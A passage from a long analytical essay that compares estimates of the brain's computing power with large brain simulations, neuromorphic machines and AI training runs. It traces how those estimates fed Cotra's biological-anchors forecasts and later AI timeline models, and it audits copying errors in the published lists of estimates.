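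Europe's candidate is JUPITER, an exascale machine at Jülich. Futurism describes a plan by Diesmann's team to combine models of smaller regions into a simulation at the scale of the human brain. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) project that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Their largest actual simulation used 1,024 graphics chips, which at their settings means 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. For bigger networks, they had four processes each build its share as if the rest existed, and did not simulate any activity. They also simulated a model of the macaque's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons on 32 chips, at about a fifteenth of real-time speed.

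Detailed neurons have remained much more expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex from 2020 with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons to keep the edges from distorting the result. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku. Feng and colleagues cite its speed as 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s. It took about 32 seconds to simulate one second, so the cost can be scaled up to a person:

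- 7.3×10^15 × 32 = 2.3×10^17 FLOPs per simulated second
- 2.3×10^17 ÷ 9 million = 2.6×10^10 FLOPs per neuron
- 2.6×10^10 × 16 billion neurons = 4×10^20 FLOP/s for the human cortex
- 2.6×10^10 × 86 billion neurons = 2×10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain

The last figure is probably too high for a model of this kind, because most neurons outside the cortex are the tiny cells of the cerebellum. But the cortex alone would still need 400 times Markram's 10^18. An exascale computer with enough memory could run such a model, but far slower than real time. These figures are for the arithmetic the program performed, so a machine that sat idle as often as LineShine did would need a rated speed much higher than them.

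### Models that fit the machine

Modha's group had run three smaller networks before the cat-scale one, each on a bigger computer. Dividing the computer's memory by the number of synapses gives nearly the same answer every time:

| Simulation | Date | Synapses | Memory | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of a mouse cortex | December 2006 | 5.2×10^10 | 1 terabyte | 19 |
| Rat cortex | April 2007 | 4.6×10^11 | 8 terabytes | 17 |
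| 1 percent of a human cortex | March 2009 | 2.0×10^12 | 32 terabytes | 16 |
| Cat cortex | November 2009 | 8.6×10^12 | 144 terabytes | 17 |

IBM's program needed about 16 bytes per synapse, so each network was about as large as the memory allowed. Each simulation was named after an animal with a cortex of roughly that size. In under three years, the simulations grew from less than half the size of a mouse cortex to more than the size of a cat cortex because the group got access to 144 times as much memory. This growth required no new knowledge about cats.

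The computers' owners had their own reasons to want simulations that used the whole machine. Berkeley Lab quotes a Livermore director who valued the cat-scale runs as a test of Dawn's hardware and software because they used all of its nodes and memory. Golosio and colleagues chose a network size per chip that would let the model run on the whole of Leonardo, the Italian supercomputer they were testing. CerebroSim's cortex has 18,432 blocks, the same as the number of nodes in the run, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

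Better software can also fit a larger network into the same memory. In older versions of NEST, every processor stored one bit for every neuron in the network, to record whether it had to receive that neuron's spikes. Diesmann explained in R&D World that with a billion neurons, these bits already took up a large part of each node's memory. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and 86 billion neurons would need about 11 gigabytes on every processor. In newer programs, each processor stores entries only for neurons that have connections there.

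The size of a simulation is weak evidence of how much computing the brain does, because size is limited by memory. A team with room for 10^13 synapses will report a network of 10^13 synapses, then extrapolate to a machine ten or a hundred times larger. In both 2009 and 2013 this extrapolation led to an exascale computer, even though the two runs imply speeds that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Neuromorphic machines

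Supercomputers lose most of their speed when simulating spiking networks, so several groups have built machines specifically for these simulations. Manufacturers often rate the machines in synaptic operations per second. Estimates of the brain's computing power based on synapse counts use the same unit, which can make the two figures look directly comparable.

SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, links a million simple processors of the kind found in mobile phones through a network designed for very small messages. Its builders, who switched on the full machine in 2018, designed it to run up to a billion point neurons in real time, about 1 percent of the number in a human brain. That requires 1,000 neurons on each processor. In *Real-Time Million-Synapse Simulation of Rat Barrel Cortex*, Sharp, Petersen and Furber ran a model of the part of a rat's cortex that handles its whiskers,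 with 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on prototypes with about a thousand processors. At that density, about 50 neurons per processor, the full machine would run about 50 million neurons.

Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth in December 2023. The machine uses reconfigurable chips and has a stated capacity of 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, which the university said rivals the estimated rate of the human brain. That figure falls within the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second that Carlsmith thought likely to arrive at the brain's synapses, but it is about a fortieth of the 10^16 connections per second that the Manchester group set as its target for a human brain.

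Intel's Hala Point, from April 2024, has 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 chips. Intel gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses and up to 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, using at most 2,600 watts. It performs more synaptic operations per second than DeepSouth and, like DeepSouth, matches some estimates for the brain. But a brain has 800 to 8,000 times as many synapses. To reach Hala Point's maximum rate, each of its synapses would have to handle about 3,000 spikes per second, while a synapse in the brain receives perhaps one. Hala Point could therefore run its own network much faster than real time, but it could not hold a human-sized one.

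The unit also does not specify what each operation does. Intel counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which may be enough to add a synaptic weight to a neuron's voltage but involve much less computation than the 50 FLOPs per spike that Sarpeshkar allowed. Updating the neurons takes additional operations, which Intel lists separately.

A peak rate also doesn't show that the chips can accommodate a brain's wiring. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes simulating the mapped brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The simulation needed twelve chips, even though Hala Point's totals work out to a million neurons and 111 million synapses per chip. It needed that many because each part of a chip limits how many connections can enter and leave it, and some of the fly's neurons have very many. The simulation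 was still far faster than one on conventional hardware.

On paper, neuromorphic machines are less energy-efficient than their reputation suggests. At full power and full speed, Hala Point uses about 7×10^-12 joules per synaptic operation, roughly twice what an Nvidia V100 uses per FLOP. Hala Point has the advantage on sparse, irregular spikes because a graphics chip runs far below its peak speed when processing them.

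### Simulating a brain and matching one

None of these runs measures how much computation it takes to do what a brain does. A simulation tracks the voltage of every neuron, whether or not that voltage affects the result, and a program that used other methods might need far less computation.

These simulations don't yet set an upper limit on the computing power needed for the brain's abilities either. A simulated brain that could see, talk and learn would set one, because the computing power it used would be enough for those abilities. The networks so far do none of this. CerebroSim can't form a memory. A version that could would have to store its synapses and keep changing them, and nobody has measured how much more computing power that would take on this scale.

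The worm *C. elegans* is a useful test of whether computing power limits brain simulation, because a model of its few hundred neurons would fit on any laptop. Yet when Seung wrote, researchers had simulated only small parts of its nervous system. They lacked good models of the individual neurons and could not tell from the wiring diagram which synapses excite and which inhibit, and a faster computer would not have solved either problem.

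## How AI forecasts have used the brain figure, 2020–2026

Moravec and Kurzweil used their brain estimates to predict when hardware would match a brain, and had to argue separately that the software would follow. By training a neural network on enough data, developers can now get software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Training takes far more computation than running the finished program, but Carlsmith noted in his review for Open Philanthropy that the hardware needed for the two is related. An estimate of the brain's speed could therefore help to estimate how much computation it would take to create the software. His colleague Ajeya Cotra attempted such an estimate in a 2020 draft report.

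### The biological anchors model

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did once many copies were running. She estimated how many FLOPs the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then how quickly that amount would become affordable.

Carlsmith had concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that the required computing power probably lay between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Cotra raised the central figure to 10^16 because engineered systems are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. She stated it per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective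 second is the time it takes to process three or four words.

She then made six guesses, or anchors, about how much computation the training would take. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives these values in its summary of her report:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Weight | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A person's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
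| Neural network, short horizon | Tasks lasting 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 15% | 10^32 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks lasting 10^3 to 10^6 subjective seconds | 30% | 3×10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks lasting 10^6 to 10^9 subjective seconds | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |

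Cotra kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume that a transformative model needs about as many FLOPs per subjective second as the brain, and as many parameters (adjustable numbers, comparable to synaptic weights) as is usual for a network of that size. Larger networks need more data. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse, which might be one sentence for a model that answers questions and years for one that runs a company. The cost is then:

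- FLOPs per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

If the first term is 10^16 and the horizon is about 30 seconds, the short-horizon median of 10^32 implies roughly 3×10^14 data points. The model would train for a total of 10^16 subjective seconds, or about 300 million years. The long-horizon median implies about 30 trillion years.

The evolution anchor uses an estimate for nematode worms instead of the human figure. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each performed as many FLOP/s as a nematode, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

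To turn FLOPs into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The model gave a 10 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

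### How much depends on the brain figure

While all three trends continue, they add up to about 1.3 doublings per year, so a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. A tenfold error in the brain figure has a larger effect under the neural network anchors, because a bigger model also needs more data. Cotra assumed that data requirements grow as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. A brain figure ten times higher therefore raises the training requirement by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63, and delays the date by 4.6 years.

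The same arithmetic gives the effect of each uncertain input over its whole range:

| Input | Range | Change in training FLOPs | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain figure, lifetime and genome anchors | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^4 | 10 years |
| Brain figure, neural network anchors | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^7.2 | 18 years |
| Horizon length | 1 to 10^9 subjective seconds | 10^9 | 23 years |
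| Choice of anchor | Lifetime to evolution | 10^13 | 33 years |

The real gaps would be wider at the later dates, since Cotra expected growth in spending and hardware to slow eventually. She considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. In the table, only the choice of anchor moves the date more than horizon length does, but the brain figure moves it nearly as much. The brain figure's effect is easy to miss because five of the six anchors share it. An error in it moves all five in the same direction, so averaging the anchors doesn't cancel it.

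### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against real training runs. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so:

- 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because she thinks new technologies usually perform worse than nature. She also drew on evidence from existing AI to support a higher figure. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10^23 FLOPs to train in 2019. Without a large upward adjustment, the lifetime anchor would have implied a substantial chance that a training run of that size could already produce a transformative model, but nobody had produced one.

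Training runs have since passed the unadjusted figure:

| | FLOPs | Human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | about 10^23 | about 0.1 |
| Google's PaLM, 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.5 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 | under 100 |

The last row gives a limit that Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The models it covers include some of the year's most capable. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more.

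Both outsiders and Anthropic had expected larger training runs. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training PaLM took more computation than a brain does in 32 years, yet PaLM could not do most of what a 32-year-old can. On that estimate, a 32-year lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. At 10^17 FLOP/s, though, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOPs, and PaLM used only a fortieth of that. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it used 250 lifetimes' worth. The comparison can't show which brain figure is correct, because a model that falls short might have had too little computation or an inferior way of learning.

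PaLM also used its computation very differently from a person. It trained on about 780 billion tokens, or some 600 billion words, while someone who read without a break for 32 years would get through about 3.5 billion words. PaLM used around 4×10^12 FLOPs per word, and the reader's brain would use around 3×10^14. PaLM therefore processed 170 times as many words, with about a seventieth as much computation on each. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The lifetime figure leaves out that earlier search, which the evolution anchor counts in full.

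Two other writers thought Cotra had given the lifetime comparison too little weight. Steven Byrnes, who had criticised Dettmers's estimate, argued in 2021 that this comparison is the natural anchor for an AI that uses the brain's own learning algorithm. Such an AI might not be able to learn in parallel. If one copy reads about trucks while another watches a baking programme, and nobody can merge what they learned into a single model, adding more machines won't shorten the training. The AI would have to go through its experience in sequence, and 32 years of experience would take about four months even on hardware that ran it at 100 times human speed. In 2023 Byrnes argued that 10^14 FLOP/s would probably be enough to run a finished AI of this kind at human speed.

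Jacob Cannell compared the total computation used to train a network with the total number of synaptic events in an animal's lifetime. He argued in 2022 that this measure explained the relative abilities of existing brains and networks fairly well. Extrapolating from it, he estimated a 75 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032. The fit is suggestive, but it depends on ranking animals and programs on one scale of ability, and there is no agreed way to do that.

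### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of imaginary conversations. In the first, set in 1988, Moravec predicts that strong AI will arrive in about 2010.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He drew an analogy to energy, saying nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He argued that the amount of computation AI needs depends on what its designers know, which changes every year.

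A shortage of energy never held AI back, which weakens the energy example. Cotra had reasons to think that a shortage of computation did. Several of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on much faster machines. That makes computation a better basis for forecasts than energy, though it doesn't show that forecasters should use the brain to estimate the amount of computation needed.

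Yudkowsky also argued that researchers would find something better than the methods of 2020 long before anyone could afford to scale those methods up to 10^35 FLOPs. He added that if Cotra's defenders called her date only a soft upper bound, then they already knew it was too late and should have moved it earlier. He gave few dates of his own. He had an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on 2030, but did not treat it as an entirely serious forecast.

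Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had confused setting a bound with pinpointing a date. The report estimated when building transformative AI with the machine learning of 2020 would become affordable if nobody found a better route, but it did not assume that such AI would be built that way. The estimate was useful to anyone who doubted that transformative AI could arrive this century. In an earlier essay on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky had called the method the best available for estimating a date but less trustworthy than, for example, models of how COVID-19 spreads, partly because it was complicated and had little history.

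Karnofsky's reply defends the claim about this century better than it defends the median of 2050, which Cotra had offered, and readers took, as a best guess. Some who liked the framework agreed with Yudkowsky that its median was too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, regarded even the medium-horizon anchor as a soft upper bound. He recalled putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030.

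### Cotra's revision and the main error

In August 2022 Cotra moved her personal median from 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had come to think that AI that automated AI research would be transformative enough, and that training on relatively short tasks might produce it. One reader found it odd that her probability rose 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but only one point a year over the next decade.

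Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews Cotra's model, drawing on a comparison of its assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. Her large error was in algorithms, whose efficiency she expected to grow about 30 percent a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

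Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers could aim directly at that score, while nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model. But the score was easy to reach by then, and efficiency has improved much faster on hard tasks.

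By comparison, the brain figure contributed little to the error. Alexander found that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates. At 10.7-fold growth, Carlsmith's whole range of 10^13 to 10^17 shifts the neural network anchors by only seven years, instead of 18.

The same correction raises the 2026 training runs relative to the anchors. Threefold improvement each year for six years is a factor of about 700, so 10^26 FLOPs in 2026 is equivalent to roughly 7×10^28 in 2020. That is above the lifetime median of 10^28 but more than a thousand times below the short-horizon median. If models of this size prove transformative, the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5 percent weight, will have been the closest.

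Alexander thought the record mostly favoured Cotra's framework, since progress had been smooth and the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The record also supports a narrower complaint by the blogger nostalgebraist, that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs that were little more than guesses. In 2020, the model could give 2030 or 2052 depending on one such input.

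### Forecasts from measured progress

Later models still used the requirement derived from the brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, or to 2030 using growth rates measured since then. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, both set the computation needed for human-level AI in the same way as Cotra.

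The AI Futures Project's own model keeps Cotra's idea of effective computation but uses tests of AI systems to estimate how much is needed. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters start from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and estimate how much more effective computation it would take to complete tasks of the length they think an Automated Coder must handle.

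That required length is as hard to pin down as Cotra's horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. Four months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that perhaps no finite length would be enough, and added two other methods, one of which uses AI companies' revenue. They preferred the other, which uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. With Kokotajlo's values, the calculation is short:

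- Uplift is 2 now and has to reach 20, so the gain over working without AI has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings
- 4.2 doublings × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

Raising the target from 20 to 32 would add less than four months. The answer is more sensitive to the doubling time and to the present uplift, which is hard to measure. One METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 in a survey.

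In November 2026 the group's timelines became much shorter. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their extrapolations use the recent pace of progress, surveys of how much AI helps researchers, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, none of which requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

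Measurements of AI systems bear more directly on the near future than a brain figure does, but they can be harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can edit the 10^15 in Cotra's spreadsheet and see how the forecast changes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's own researchers remained very uncertain how to interpret it.

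## How the published estimates were compiled and a central value chosen

Cotra took her brain figure from Carlsmith's 2020 review. Carlsmith based his survey of earlier estimates on two older lists, one an appendix to the 2008 emulation roadmap and the other in a 2012 paper about monitoring the brain with nanorobots. Some figures differ between lists by a factor of a million or more, usually because someone compiling a list made a mistake. These differences affect how wide the range of published estimates appears.

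### From one list to the next

Sandberg and Bostrom collected 18 entries for the roadmap. Thirteen give a rate of computation and five give only an amount of memory. They converted units where they could, but the rates are still in six units, from MIPS to terabytes per second. They also kept entries they had reason to doubt, including a memory estimate of 10^8432 bits, which they describe in a footnote as far above the physical limit on how much information matter can hold. Six of the 18 entries come from Bostrom himself or from people who attended the 2007 workshop.

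Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, adapted part of this list. They left out most of the memory estimates, added a few others, and multiplied FLOP/s by 32 to get bits per second, as if each FLOP handled one 32-bit number. They don't seem to have checked every original source, since they write that Fiala "seems to have assumed" certain inputs, which are the ones in the roadmap. They also left out Freitas's own 1996 estimate.

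Martins and colleagues wanted to know how much data the nanorobots would have to transmit if one sat at every synapse and recorded each spike. Their own estimate, summed over neuron types and brain regions, is 4.3×10^15 spikes per second, with a stated error of about 20 percent. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is an average of 4 to 43 spikes per second at each synapse, well above the 0.1 to 1 Hz that the energy evidence suggests, so the true uncertainty is much larger than 20 percent. They warned that their method could overstate how much information the brain processes, because thousands of synapses receive the same spike.

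AI Impacts reproduced the roadmap's list without reviewing it, and warned that some entries "do not appear superficially credible". It gave the overall range as 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. At least one later reference work cites AI Impacts for the claim that an exascale computer, at 10^18 FLOP/s, equals the brain at the level of neurons. That figure seems to be the roadmap's uncorrected estimate for a spiking network.

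Carlsmith drew on both lists, quoted many of the originals in his notes and added newer estimates. He noticed the roadmap's mistake about spiking networks but miscopied some other figures.

### Checking the entries

This table compares six entries with the original estimate or, for Seitz and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, with the product of the inputs. Figures are in operations per second unless marked otherwise:

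| Estimate | Original or recalculated | Roadmap, 2008 | Martins and colleagues, 2012 | Carlsmith, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | 1.4×10^11 bits/s, or 2.8×10^20 bits in a lifetime | 10^20 bits of memory | 1.48×10^11 bits/s | 10^11 bits/s |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 10^14 | – | 10^14 |
| Seitz | at least 4×10^16 | 2×10^12 | 2×10^16 and 2×10^18 | – |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2×10^21 | 1.2×10^18 | 1.2×10^18 | – |
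| Thagard, 2002 | 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^21 |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | 10^28 | 10^28 | 10^28 | 10^21 |

Von Neumann's estimate appears as storage in the first list and as a rate in the other two. Martins and colleagues seem to have worked backwards from his lifetime total. Dividing 2.8×10^20 bits by the exact number of seconds in 60 years gives 1.48×10^11 bits per second, whereas von Neumann started from 1.4×10^11 and rounded the lifetime to 2×10^9 seconds. The difference is trivial, but turning the entry into a rate put it at the bottom of the range. The rate measures the brain's input, not its computation.

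The roadmap's inputs for Seitz are 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses per neuron and 40 Hz. Multiplying the lowest neuron count by the other two inputs gives 4×10^16 synaptic operations per second. The listed result, 2×10^12, is 50 billion times 40, which omits the synapses. Seitz describes the synapses as shared. Counting each one once instead of twice gives 2×10^16, one of the two figures in the 2012 list. The other, 2×10^18, assumes 200 Hz and up to 100,000 synapses per neuron.

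The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are a standard model of how ion channels produce a spike. The roadmap's estimate for this model, in a row that names no source, divides each of 10^11 neurons into 10^4 compartments and allows 1,200 FLOP/s for each compartment, for a total of 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s. The 1,200 is almost certainly per millisecond, which would make the total 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s. Elsewhere the roadmap allows about 1,000 FLOPs per compartment per millisecond, or a million per second, and Carlsmith gives about the same rate for a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. The row's memory figure of 1.12×10^28 bits is too high by a factor of 10^11, because 14 bytes in each of 10^15 compartments is 1.12×10^17 bits. Martins and colleagues copied the row's FLOP/s figure and attributed it to Sandberg.

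Carlsmith lists both Thagard's protein count and Tuszynski's microtubule estimate as 10^21. That number may have been copied by mistake from Dettmers's estimate, which appears later in the same sentence and is in fact about 10^21. Thagard's own figure would be 10^26 if his multiplication were corrected.

The roadmap's inputs for Fiala are 10^14 synapses, 16 bytes per synapse and 100 updates per second. These give 160,000 terabytes per second, but the roadmap lists 256,000. Using 1.6×10^14 synapses gives both the listed rate and his memory figure, so the mismatch probably comes from a rounded synapse count rather than an error in the result.

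### How wide the range is

The width of the range depends mostly on a few entries at either end:

| Entries included | Lowest | Highest | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the estimates, plus the roadmap's simulation of single molecules | 10^11 | 10^43 | 32 |
| The 2012 list, in bits per second | 1.48×10^11 | 3.2×10^29 | 18 |
| The same list without the factor of 32 | 1.48×10^11 | 10^28 | 17 |
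| The range AI Impacts gives | 10^12 | 10^28 | 16 |
| Without von Neumann, and with Seitz corrected | 10^13 | 10^28 | 15 |
| Also without proteins and microtubules | 10^13 | 10^21 | 8 |
| Only the synapse counts in the roadmap's list | 10^14 | 10^18 | 4 |

To get 15 orders of magnitude, one also has to use Merkle's overall range, which starts at 10^13, instead of the lowest of his retina figures, 10^12. The range is just as wide, from 10^11 to 10^26, if one keeps von Neumann's 10^11, leaves out Tuszynski and corrects Thagard's multiplication.

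Leaving out Thagard and Tuszynski removes seven orders of magnitude from the top of the range. This is reasonable because both estimates exceed what the brain's power supply allows if each operation erases a bit. The remaining range, 10^13 to 10^21, better shows how much people who study the question disagree. Even this range has Dettmers's figure at the top, which Byrnes's criticism would reduce by a factor of about 50,000.

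### Units named after people

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall dealt with the disagreement by naming a unit after each position. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* reprints the passage from his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. HEPP stands for "human equivalent processing power", and Hall rated brains and computers by the exponent of their operations per second:

- **Kurzweil HEPP, 16.** Up to 10^11 neurons, with up to 10^4 connections each, fire up to 10^2 times per second. The exponents add up to 17. Hall subtracted one because these are all maximums and the brain doesn't run at full capacity all the time.
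- **Moravec HEPP, 13.5.** This is the average of the exponents in Moravec's two books, 13 and 14, and comes to about 3×10^13.
- **Minsky HEPP, 11.** The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky kept insisting that existing computers were already powerful enough for AI, so Hall used the speed of a top-end personal computer of the time.

Only the Moravec unit comes from a calculation by the person it is named after. Kurzweil had also arrived at about 10^16, but from different inputs. The Minsky unit is not based on any information about the brain, and the same reasoning would have given a much lower number if Hall had written ten years earlier.

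Hall's best guess was the Moravec unit. He assumed that the computing power available at a given price grows by 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, so using Kurzweil's unit instead would move the predicted date of cheap human-level hardware ten years later, and using Minsky's would move it ten years earlier.

### A poll and a forecasting question

Another way to choose a central value is to poll a group of people. In the roadmap's workshop poll, participants favoured levels of detail that need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, but they were discussing how to emulate a particular brain. Using their answer as an estimate for AI would assume that a machine has to copy the brain's biology to match its abilities.

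Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power human-level intelligence would need to run at roughly human speed. The question assumes that by 2075 someone has built a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or some other computer that equals human intelligence. He meant to collect estimates more than to make a prediction. The question resolves when someone publishes a figure accurate to within a factor of five.

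The three possible systems could need very different amounts of computing power. On the roadmap's figures, an emulation with detailed ion channels needs 10^22 FLOP/s, ten million times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's tasks. A forecast therefore depends on guesses about both the brain and which kind of machine will come first.

### How Carlsmith arrived at 10^15

Carlsmith got his main range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, by multiplying his estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second by 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^15 FLOP/s.

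In an appendix, he gives probabilities for how much computing power a fairly brain-like model would need. The model has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, and these play roughly the same roles as in the brain:

| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | 15% | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 45% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 75% |
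| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 95% |
| More than 10^21 | 5% | 100% |

Carlsmith's running total of probabilities passes 50 percent just above 10^15 FLOP/s, and he gives his median as around 10^15. He separately judges that 10^15 is probably enough for the brain's tasks, and that judgment covers any kind of program. The average would be far higher than the median, because the 5 percent chance of more than 10^21 alone adds at least 5×10^19 FLOP/s, 50,000 times the median. The median is the more useful summary here, but quoting only 10^15 leaves out the 25 percent chance Carlsmith gives that such a model needs over a hundred times more.

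These probabilities are judgments. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, talked to more than 30 experts but did not try to get a representative sample, and he thought the way he found them might favour low estimates. The experts also disagreed about the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Because there is so little evidence either way, an expert's estimate can depend largely on which starting point they choose.

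He checked his range against programs that recognise images. One such program, running ten times per second, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith made three different guesses about how much bigger it would have to be to see as well as a person, and about what share of the brain's visual areas does the same job:

| Size needed to match human vision | Share of the brain it would replace | Result for the whole brain, FLOP/s |
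|---|---|---|
| 10 times bigger | 10% of the visual cortex | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 100 times bigger | 1% of the visual cortex | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1,000 times bigger | 1% of the primary visual cortex | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

The results fit his range well, but he admitted that the factor of 1,000 was "basically just pulled out of thin air". He treated the comparison as only weak evidence that the range was not far too low.

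Recent models of the retina gave higher estimates. Researchers trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, and Carlsmith estimated that doing this for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave these results little weight because nobody had tried to make the networks as small as possible, and because reproducing every spike may take far more computation than performing the retina's function. Both objections are reasonable, but someone who trusted the retina models more would have chosen a higher central value from the same evidence.

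### Why agreement between estimates is weak evidence

Carlsmith lists nine estimates that multiply a synapse count by a firing rate, and most fall between 10^14 and 10^17. He warns that they are "strongly correlated", because if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

Suppose each of the nine estimates is typically wrong by a factor of ten for its own reasons, and all nine are wrong by another factor of ten for the same reason. Averaging the nine exponents reduces the first error to about a factor of two, because independent errors partly cancel (one order of magnitude divided by the square root of nine is a third of an order of magnitude). The shared error stays at a factor of ten, however many estimates are averaged.

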